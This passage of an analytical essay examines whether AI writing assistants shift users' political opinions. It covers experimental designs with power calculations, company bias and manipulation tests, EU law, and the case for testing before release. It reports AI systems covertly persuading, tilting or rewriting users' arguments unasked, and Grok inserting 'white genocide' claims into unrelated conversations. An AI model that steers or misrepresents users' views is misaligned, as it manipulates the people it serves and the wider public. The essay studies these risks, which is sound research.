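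Companies already do most of what this measurement would require. @Scale's *Confidently Building Social Connections* describes how Facebook developed "Write with AI", which suggests edits to people's posts. Facebook's engineers tracked how often users clicked on suggestions and shared the resulting posts, but the account describes no measure of opinion. OpenAI has gone further by combining surveys with usage data. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) applied automated classifiers to more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A separate 28-day trial measured loneliness and dependence among 981 people using different versions of ChatGPT. The same design could have included a question about a political issue.

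If 1% of users respond to the survey, getting 39,000 answers per group takes 3.9 million users per group, which a large company can manage. The survey is still the weak point, because a tiny difference in who responds would ruin the result. Suppose half the users support a policy (scored 1) and half oppose it (scored −1), so that the standard deviation is 1. If the assistant's lean irritates opponents so that 0.96% of them respond instead of 1%, supporters will make up 51% of that group's respondents. The group's average will rise by 0.02, which is as large as the effect the researchers are looking for, although nobody has changed their mind.

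This could well happen. People who used the covert chatbot for eight weeks were more likely than the control group to say that it felt biased, and less willing to keep using it. They answered the final survey as often as everyone else, but the researchers paid them $10 for it.

The best-known collaborations between a platform and outside academics are the studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. An experiment with 23,377 Facebook users cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* describes another of these experiments, which reduced reshared posts and also found no effect on polarized opinions. If 23,377 people were split into two equal groups and their baseline answers correlated at 0.7 with their later ones, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.026, but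 only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a shift of 0.02.

A Facebook experiment published in 2012 covered 61 million people, enough to detect far smaller effects. It tested whether seeing that friends had voted would encourage people to vote. The researchers could check turnout against public voting records for some users, so this measure didn't depend on who chose to answer a survey. But those records don't show whom a person voted for.

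### Paying people to change what they use

Researchers outside a company can't alter its product, but they can pay people to use it differently. Gauthier and colleagues did this on X in 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They randomly assigned people to one of these feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

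People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on an index of policy priorities and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Those who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change. This seems to be partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after switching it off.

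The easiest experiment is to pay existing users to stop using their writing assistant. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers paid ChatGPT users $40 a week to give up AI for two weeks. The control group gave it up for one day, so that both groups had a similar task and were less likely to guess the purpose or drop out. A version of this experiment could ask people to turn off autocomplete. But if an assistant has already shifted someone's opinion and the shift lasts, turning it off will change nothing, and researchers could wrongly conclude that it never had an effect. Giving an assistant to people who have never used one avoids this problem, though such people are becoming harder to find. The sample would also have to be larger than the deactivation study's 625 people, which was only enough to detect shifts of about 0.22 or more.

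Some people will ignore the researchers' request, and others will do what it asks without being paid. To estimate the effect of use itself, researchers treat the random encouragement as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that changes whether people use the assistant but has no other influence on their opinions. The estimate is:

effect of use = (average opinion with encouragement − average without) / (share using it with encouragement − share without)

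Velez and colleagues used this formula for their covert chatbot. Being assigned to the chatbot shifted opinion by 0.034 and raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those people was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07.

This is the effect on people who use the assistant because of the encouragement, and it may differ for enthusiasts who would have used it anyway. The formula also assumes that encouragement never puts people off using the assistant, and that it affects opinion only through use. The last assumption would fail if researchers encouraged one group to write about politics with an assistant and left the other group alone, because writing about politics can shift opinions by itself. A better design would encourage both groups to write about politics and give each group an assistant with a different political lean.

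The division also doesn't recover lost precision. If encouragement raises use by 20 percentage points and using the assistant shifts opinion by 0.2, the groups differ by only 0.04, and detecting that difference takes about 9,800 people per group.

### Launches, bans and faulty instructions

When a company changes an assistant for one group of people before another, researchers can use the delay to compare the two groups. The best example, and the closest thing to a field experiment on a writing assistant, comes from the petition website Change.org. In 2023, it introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The tool became fully available in the United States, Britain and Canada ten weeks before it did in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) collected 1.5 million petitions and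 compared the trends. They used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in Australia from the change in the countries with the tool.

Petitions, which previously had a median length of 110 words, became about 55 words longer and more similar to one another. Judges rated petitions from people with access to the tool as better written and more persuasive, but the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (95% interval 1.55 to 7.74). Text that persuades judges therefore doesn't necessarily persuade the public. The share may have fallen because readers have limited attention, so a petition gains little from being more persuasive if all the others are too.

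Corpus and colleagues didn't measure what the petitioners believed, and no field experiment on a writing assistant appears to have done so. Surveys before and after the launch in each country could have measured this, but difference-in-differences assumes that opinion would have moved in parallel in all the countries without the tool. That assumption is less of a problem for petition length. If national opinion on an issue ordinarily drifts by 0.03 standard deviations in ten weeks, a shift of 0.02 can't be distinguished from the drift. Surveying more people won't help, because there are still only four countries.

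Bans work the same way in reverse. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023, and economists used the block to study programmers' output. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), output fell sharply but soon recovered as Italians found ways around the block. *Beyond Code* (2025) explains that this dilutes the estimate, because people who still have access count as having lost it. If 40% of users got around a ban, an average shift of 0.02 would look like 0.012, and the sample would have to be almost three times as large to detect it. Outages are harder to get around, but they usually last hours, which is probably too short to change anyone's opinion on an issue like the death penalty.

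A sudden change in a model's instructions could be more useful, because it alters the model's lean while people keep using the product as before. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. If researchers had already been running a daily survey on people's views about South Africa and which chatbot they used, they could have compared Grok's users with everyone else before and after the change. But an episode this blatant also gets news coverage, which can also shift opinions. A change that nobody noticed would avoid this problem, but researchers can't time a survey around a change they don't know about.

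### Altering the suggestions without the company

A browser extension lets researchers change what people see on a website without the owner's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which Science published in 2025, describes one for X. The extension intercepted new posts, sent them to the researchers' server for scoring and reordered them before the user saw them. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign, increasing or decreasing people's exposure to hostile partisan content changed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

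A similar extension could intercept an email program's suggestions and replace some of them with ones that lean the other way or don't lean either way. This would randomize the suggestions' lean while people write their own messages on subjects they choose, which no experiment on writing assistants has yet done.

Speed would be a problem. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, notes that people often give up or switch tasks after delays of about ten seconds. An inline suggestion has to appear much faster than that, before the writer moves on. These extensions also run in desktop browsers, so they miss whatever people write in phone apps. An extension that reads drafts of private emails raises far greater privacy concerns than one that reorders public posts.

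Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building the product themselves, as Velez and colleagues did with their chatbot. They gave participants four weeks to get used to it before the experiment began, and participants' trust in it grew slightly over that time. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) suggest using open social networks such as Bluesky, which let outsiders build apps for reading and posting. A research team could offer an app with a writing assistant, randomly vary which way the assistant leans, and track what people post to a real audience. However, the people who install such an app would not be typical of the public, and a few thousand users would be enough only if most of them wrote about the issue being studied.

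### When users influence one another

All these comparisons assume that one person's assistant doesn't affect anyone else's opinion. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that the Facebook and Instagram experiments violated this assumption. People with a chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through the algorithm and reshared.

The same would happen with a writing assistant, because people in the control group read what people in the other group write. Suppose half the users of a network get a biased assistant. Using it shifts their opinions by 0.02, and reading their posts shifts everyone's opinions by 0.01. The total shift is then 0.03 in the group with the assistant and 0.01 in the control group, so the measured effect is 0.02. If everyone had the assistant, there would be twice as many slanted posts to read, and the total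 shift would be 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The experiment would miss half of this shift, even without the repeated rounds of influence that network models add.

The usual remedy is to randomize whole groups of people who mostly read each other, such as towns, schools or workplaces. But people in the same town tend to have similar opinions, so each additional resident adds less information. For groups of m people, the required sample grows by a factor of:

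1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between towns or workplaces, rather than within them. If ρ is 0.01 and each town has 1,000 participants, the factor is about 11, so the number of people needed per group rises from 39,000 to about 430,000, in 430 towns. With workplaces of 50 people, the factor is only 1.5, but people also read posts from outside their workplace, so more of the influence spreads between the groups.

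Researchers could measure the assistant's influence on readers separately from its influence on the writers who use it by varying the share of users who get it. They could give it to nobody in some towns, to half the users in others and to everyone in the rest. People without the assistant in towns where half the users have it differ from people in towns where nobody does only in what their neighbours write, so a difference in their opinions would measure the effect of reading it.

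Randomizing by place would also allow a direct test of the Pennsylvania claim. The state has about 9,000 voting precincts, and each one publishes its results. A company could give users in some precincts a more balanced assistant for the months before an election and compare the results, with no survey at all. Moving 20,000 of 7 million voters changes a candidate's share by 0.29 percentage points. If a typical precinct departs from the statewide swing by 3 points, the number required is:

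15.7 × (3 / 0.29)² ≈ 1,700 precincts per group

Pennsylvania has more than enough precincts. The true number needed would be higher, because people read posts from other precincts and companies often know only roughly where a user lives. The greater obstacle is ethical. If the claim is right, the experiment would change how thousands of people vote in a real election, and most of them would not have agreed to take part.

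## What do AI companies and regulators test for today?

Some of the main tests that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have described in public score a model's answers for political bias without involving any people, and others measure how well a model can persuade or manipulate in conversation. None measures people's opinions before and after they write with an assistant. A company could measure this before releasing a model, without an experiment on voters. About 800 volunteers would be enough to look for an effect as large as the one on social media.

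### Tests for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. The versions range from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. On immigration, the charged conservative version includes the claim that "our country is being invaded", while the neutral one asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each of the tested model's answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

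The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Answers to charged liberal questions were less balanced than answers to charged conservative ones.

All of OpenAI's published examples are questions, so the test may be a poor guide to how models draft and edit. Of the faults it counts, amplifying the user's view is closest to what Röttger and colleagues found, since assistance made their writers seem more extreme. But the test doesn't count one-sided coverage as a fault when the user has asked for one side, and people who want help with an opinion piece usually have.

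OpenAI also scored a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. Most of those responses had nothing to do with politics, though. If politics makes up half a percent of ChatGPT use, as it does of Claude use in the United States, the share of political responses with signs of bias could be as high as:

0.01% / 0.5% = 2%

That is still low, but it is 200 times the published figure.

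Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models since February 2025. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes an automated version of the test, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides. Some are for persuasive essays or stories, so this test is closer to drafting than the companies' other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks whether the two answers in a pair are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether each acknowledges the other side, and whether either is a refusal.

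In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These scores are far higher than those Phan and colleagues reported for consistent framing, which ranged from 25% to 47% across seven frontier models. The two tests didn't cover all the same models, but the scores probably differ mainly because Phan and colleagues looked for differences in caveats and moralizing, while Anthropic's main score measures depth and evidence. Anthropic warns that other measures of bias might give quite different results.

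When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same answers, the two graders agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The agreement between models is only partly reassuring, because models from different companies tend to lean the same way on political issues and could overlook the same faults.

A larger gap is that each of the paired requests takes a side. A model that wrote equally strong essays for and against the death penalty on request would get full marks, even if it argued against the death penalty whenever a user asked for an essay on the subject without specifying a side. Anthropic's list of task types also doesn't include editing a user's own text.

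Anthropic tested Claude with the instructions it adds on its own website, where it tells the model to be balanced. Companies that build products on Claude don't have to use those instructions, and Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change a model's even-handedness. So a 95% score for Claude doesn't show how a writing product built on it would behave.

### Tests for manipulation

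Google sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, which it calls critical capability levels. In September 2025, it announced one for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm.

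An unintended lean in a writing assistant would probably never reach this threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, still classes manipulation as misuse, which requires somebody with bad intentions. The update added lower thresholds to catch less extreme risks sooner, but only for weapons, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend). Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release, and reassesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities. A new version that leaned further to one side but was no more capable wouldn't need another assessment.

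Google DeepMind measures manipulation with the chat studies that Akbulut and colleagues describe. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls these evaluations the foundation for how Google tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The studies measured behaviour as well as belief. In the part about public policy, after giving their final opinion, participants could sign a petition, write a short statement supporting it and donate some of their pay. They had no assistant to help them write the statement.

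Chatting with the model about public policy changed more minds than reading information cards. A model told to use manipulative tactics did no better than one given only a covert goal, although it used such tactics in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for the other model. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how far opinions will move, at least on this subject. Results for participants in India differed from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't assume that a test result from one country will hold in another.

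Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish nudging from manipulation, so latent persuasion falls outside what Google set out to measure. But they recognize that slight harm to individuals can add up to large-scale harm to society.

xAI's test is much simpler. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports results on a game called MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns, without saying it first or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small, older Grok model, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concludes that the new model doesn't pose a significant risk from advanced persuasion.

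A word game between two models is weak evidence for that conclusion, because steering a small model towards a word has little in common with changing a person's opinion. A model that does badly at the game could still be good at persuading people. The card also reports that Grok's answers change substantially with the user's apparent beliefs 35% to 38% of the time, but this measures flattery rather than a consistent lean. The card includes no test of political bias, although outside researchers have found that Grok leans conservative on Swedish policy and favours pro-life posts on X.

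### Persuasion in OpenAI's safety frameworks

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main dangers to check before release. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its plan for severe risks, the company tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The highest risk level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests.

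In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. It would be hard to show that a gradual shift in public opinion meets the last criterion.

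Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepting that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but arguing that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from preparing for it. The change probably made little difference for writing assistants, because the old category covered how persuasive a model could be, not which opinions it favored unprompted.

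A year later, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU rules. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. For the other three, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For manipulation, it sets no risk levels and says its approach is at an early stage. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable, but OpenAI has not yet set one for manipulation.

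OpenAI argues that companies may deal with many of these risks better by monitoring a product after release than by testing a model beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, because the danger depends on who runs them and how many people they reach. It makes less sense for an accidental lean, which is present in the model's text before release and involves no malicious users for investigators to find.

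### What makers of writing products and governments have done

Microsoft owns LinkedIn and puts writing assistance into Outlook and Word. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added harmful manipulation to its list of high-risk capabilities in February. For weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, the framework describes what a model at each of four risk levels could do. For manipulation, it says only that Microsoft is researching how to evaluate models and how much risk to accept. Microsoft decides which models need closer study by using benchmarks that measure general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering, not political lean.

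The framework also says that risks from persuasion often depend on the product and how people use it. That would be a good reason to test Outlook's suggestions as well as the model behind them. Instead, Microsoft points to its rule against using its AI services to intentionally misinform or manipulate people, which doesn't cover suggestions that unintentionally favor one opinion.

LinkedIn has dropped its tool for improving posts, which inspired the editing audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues, and has launched a proofreader. A proofreader should change less of a user's text, but Abdulhai and colleagues found that models sometimes altered an argument when asked only to fix the grammar. LinkedIn would therefore still need to check how the new tool affects the opinions users express.

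Among governments, Britain's has probably done the most relevant work. Researchers at its AI Security Institute led the study of persuasive chatbots by Hackenburg and colleagues. Hackenburg also co-wrote the studies by Röttger and colleagues, which involved a writing assistant but didn't measure whether the writers changed their minds.

| Test | What the model receives | What researchers score | Do people take part? | Are opinions measured before and after? |
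|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, political bias (October 2025) | About 500 questions on 100 topics | Five kinds of bias, judged by a model | No | No |
| Anthropic, even-handedness (November 2025) | 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite sides, including essays | Similarity of the two answers, opposing views and refusals, judged by a model | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation (March 2026) | Instructions to promote one side in a chat | Changes in belief and behaviour, and manipulative tactics | Yes, 10,101 | Yes, around a chat |
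| xAI, manipulation (April 2026) | A secret codeword and a chat with another model | Whether the other model says the word | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute, persuasion (2025) | Instructions to promote one side | Change in agreement with a statement | Yes, almost 77,000 | Yes, around a chat or message |

### What EU law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules on this subject. Its AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The ban on manipulative techniques has applied since February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Most of the remaining rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing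 those for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It can apply even when the distortion is an effect of the technique rather than its aim. A biased writing assistant would rarely meet these conditions. Its suggestions are visible on the screen, so they are unlikely to count as subliminal, and an accidental bias isn't purposeful. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations in a survey answer is also far less serious than a decision that causes significant harm.

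Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they train and test them. Article 55 also requires providers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk.

Companies can show they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The Code describes this as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, directed at large populations or important decision-makers. It emphasises cases where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

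The Code has clearly affected what companies write. Microsoft lists the Code's completion among its reasons for updating its framework, and OpenAI uses its governance framework as its public summary of compliance. The effect on testing is harder to see. Neither company describes a pre-release test for manipulation in these documents. xAI, which agreed to the Code's safety chapter, uses the codeword game as the test for manipulation in its April system card.

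### Does tilted editing fall outside the law?

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a model which tilts its users' text is problematic but legal in the EU. They doubt that Article 53 of the AI Act obliges a company to test for this, and think it unlikely to count as a systemic risk under Article 55. The Act treats systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence elections or voting, but an ordinary editing tool has no such purpose. The same team writes in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act don't directly address influence through drafting and editing.

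The title of the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* is more definite than the paper. Tsirtsis and colleagues mostly write that the rules are "unlikely" to apply or that their application is unclear, and that proof of an effect on opinion or voting could change whether they apply. They also describe the AI Act as not yet in force, but the duties that matter most here already are.

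The paper's legal analysis doesn't discuss the Code of Practice, which weakens its argument in one respect. The paper takes systemic risk to mean things like illegal, false or discriminatory content, and an edit that favours one side needn't be any of these. But the Act's definition also covers serious negative effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole, and the Code names manipulation. If a company deliberately set a widely used assistant to favour one side, as the researchers did in the co-writing experiments, it would be hard to argue that the Code didn't apply. Most participants in those experiments didn't notice the bias, which fits the Code's focus on influence that people can't detect.

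The leans that audits have found in ordinary assistants are accidental, so they are hard to describe as the "strategic" distortion the Code refers to. The Code also lets signatories choose their own tests, so a company could assess manipulation in chats without ever examining edits.

The threshold of 10²⁵ calculations leaves another gap. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. Google trained Gemma 3 12B, the model that Tsirtsis and colleagues examined in most detail, on about 12 trillion tokens:

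6 × 12 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 9 × 10²³

That is less than a tenth of the threshold, so the duties for systemic risk would not normally apply to this model, even if a social network used it to edit millions of posts. Article 55 also applies to the model's provider, but a different company can write the instructions for a product that uses the model. In the case of "Explain this post" on X, one line of instructions accounted for most of the bias.

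Article 50, on transparency, would be of limited help. It requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. Someone who approves an edited post before publishing it might well qualify for this exception. Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, unless the AI only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the meaning. A tool that turned opposition into support would presumably lose that exception, but somebody would first have to measure how it changes meaning. Even then, the mark would not show which way the tool had shifted the opinion expressed.

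For assistants built into large social networks, the Digital Services Act may be more useful. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a court would count slanted edits as such a risk until researchers show that the edits affect opinions or votes. They also question whether the EU will enforce the law against American companies, though the European Commission fined X €120 million under it in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

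## Should labs test for opinion shifts before release, and how?

Companies should check a writing assistant for political lean before they release it. If they find a strong lean, they should test whether the assistant shifts users' opinions. The check takes little work, and nobody else can do it in time. The evidence doesn't justify a large experiment before every release, because nobody has yet shown that an ordinary assistant changes what its users believe.

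### Why users won't catch the problem themselves

Companies learn about many faults from complaints, but most people who used the biased assistants in the experiments didn't notice the bias, and warnings didn't protect them. Warnings may work better in a chat. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some people a general warning before a conversation with a model that was meant to change their minds, and report that it helped. Users of a writing assistant may find it harder to know what to watch for, because a suggestion looks like their own next sentence.

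Some users do sense a bias. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, people with the covert chatbot rated it about an eighth of a point more biased on a five-point scale than the control group did. A company would have trouble spotting a difference that small in customer feedback, and couldn't tell from it which issue was responsible.

Competition may not reduce distortion either. Röttger and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to make assistants distort less, because writers prefer the text that misrepresents them.

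A model's bias is more serious than a human editor's because the model has many more users. An editor with strong views affects a few writers, and other editors have different views. If millions of people use the same model, its bias pushes them all in the same direction, which is why Science News warns that it could sway a whole population. Jakesch and colleagues add that text written with a model may end up in the training data of later models, which could then be more biased in the same direction. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens with opinions.

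Another, simpler reason to test is that people know little about whether and how AI shifts opinions. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that humanity understands AI's persuasive abilities far less than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

### What a study would cost

Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter of the shift in the social media experiment. The usual formula gives:

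15.7 / 0.05² = 6,280 people per group

Jakesch and colleagues paid each participant $1.50 in 2023, so two groups would cost:

2 × 6,280 × $1.50 ≈ $19,000

That covers participant fees for one issue, but not staff time or the recruitment website's commission. It is still a small sum for a company that trains large language models.

A shift of 0.05 standard deviations is small but not trivial. If opinion follows a bell curve and is evenly split, such a shift moves about 2% of people across the midpoint. If a million people wrote about a ballot measure with the assistant, around 20,000 would change sides, at least briefly.

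Detecting the same effect among ordinary users after release would take 628,000 people per group if only 10% of them wrote about the issue.

### Would an ordinary assistant shift anyone's opinion?

The main objection to testing is that the co-writing experiments used models instructed to take a side. Bhat and colleagues say their strongest conclusions apply to opinionated assistants and may not extend to more neutral ones. This is a good reason to test the assistant people will use, rather than assume it has the same effect as a deliberately biased one.

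Two experiments with chatbots suggest that models can influence people without instructions to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, six models with only minimal instructions to act as discussion partners shifted people's views on policy relative to the control group. The shifts were modest compared with those in studies where researchers told models to persuade.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 US adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any value. The control group read a fixed set of AI-written considerations instead. Afterwards, those who had chatted gave personal goals more weight relative to social ones than the control group did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations depending on the model. The effect is striking,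 but if the four groups were equal in size, each had only 50 people. All three models were compared with the same control group, so an unusual control group would make all three look influential. The study also used a questionnaire about values, which doesn't measure opinion on any policy.

The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, in which everyone gave advice without AI. This supports another objection, that shifts may be too brief to matter. When Velez and colleagues had people discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, some of the effect remained three weeks later, but nobody has followed up users of a biased writing assistant. If their opinions return to normal within an hour, the case for testing is much weaker. Testing would still have some value, because some people write about an issue just before they vote on it, and a published post stays slanted after its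 author's opinion has moved back. A follow-up survey would show how much of the shift lasts, at little extra cost.

### Does persuasion in a study carry over to real life?

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks other obstacles will limit AI's influence. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. The best evidence of AI's persuasiveness comes from experiments that pay people to talk with a chatbot. Outside these experiments, a persuader first has to get people's attention and then change views they already hold.

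Simon accepts that AI can persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a model was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a charity. But Simon also cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. Chatbots are therefore a quarter to a half cheaper, which is useful to a campaign but not revolutionary.

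*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, although any campaign or intelligence agency can now use AI models. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues helps explain why. Their covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and its mentions totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive chat.

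Getting attention is much less of a problem for a writing assistant. The user has already opened it, and the suggestion appears in the sentence they are writing, so its maker doesn't have to pay to reach anybody. The absence of visible effects is also weak evidence that writing assistants don't shift opinions, since no field experiment has measured what their users believe.

Simon's argument is stronger on how rarely assistants have the opportunity to shift opinions. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.3% of conversations concerned immigration and 0.04% concerned abortion. A test that measures only the shift among people who write about an issue could make a rare problem look common, so companies also need to measure how many people write about it.

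In another article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results soon, and that a steady loss of trust in institutions is the greater danger. This partly supports testing, because if outsiders discovered that a popular assistant had been slanting posts for a year, many people would trust it and its maker less, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

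### Is the effort better spent on graver risks?

Companies also test whether their models could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. If a company has to choose, those tests should come first. But a test for opinion shifts needs survey researchers, not experts on pathogens or hacking, so it needn't take many resources away from the other tests.

Delay is a more serious drawback. A study with a baseline survey weeks before the writing task and a follow-up weeks after it could easily take two months. Companies can avoid most of this delay. Researchers can collect the baseline answers before the model is finished, since those answers don't depend on it, and the company can release the assistant before the follow-up results arrive. Only the writing task then has to fit between the end of training and the release.

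### Balanced compared with what?

People don't agree on what a neutral assistant would write. An assistant that split its suggestions evenly between the two sides of the abortion debate would seem biased to anyone who thinks one side has much better arguments. If it matched public opinion instead, its suggestions would have to differ between countries and change as opinion changed. On questions with a factual answer, such as whether an approved genetically modified crop is safe to eat, accurate suggestions should favour one side, and a shift in users' opinions may correct a mistaken belief.

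*DeliberationBench* proposes a standard that doesn't require agreement on the right answer. In a *deliberative poll*, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. If a model moves people in the same direction as deliberation does, its influence is more likely to be the kind people would accept. Across 65 policy proposals, the six models' influence tended to match the results of four earlier polls. Unlike deliberation, though, talking with a model didn't bring people's opinions closer together.

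This standard is useful for interpreting a shift but wouldn't work as a pass mark. These polls cover few issues, go out of date and include only Americans. Somebody also has to choose what goes into the briefings. The researchers advise against training models to match the polls. A model could use worse means to move people in the same direction as the polls did, or move them the other way because it gave them better information.

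Researchers can measure an assistant's influence without first deciding what is neutral. They can compare two versions of it whose tilts differ by a known amount (the tilt being the share of texts in favour minus the share against). Suppose that one version has a tilt of 0.5 and the other −0.1, and that their users' opinions end up 0.12 standard deviations apart:

0.12 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.2 standard deviations per unit of tilt

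This figure doesn't depend on where one places the neutral point. People would still disagree about how far the assistant should lean, but they would know how much its lean affects users' opinions.

A related worry is that companies would remove the tilt by making everything bland. Suppose an assistant moves supporters' posts from 0.9 to 0.7, on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and opponents' posts from 0.1 to 0.3. The average movement is zero, so the assistant would pass a test for tilt, even though it misrepresents every user by halving the strength of their position. Users may also dislike the result, as they did when reranking made their paragraphs less extreme.

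Tests should apply different standards to different requests. If the user has taken a position, the assistant should express it about as strongly as the user did. Tests should penalize the assistant's own lean only when the user has left the position open.

### Auditing the text first

A full test could have three stages: an audit of the assistant's text, an experiment with writers, and monitoring after release. This design draws on published methods that no company or research team appears to have combined, and the thresholds are only illustrative.

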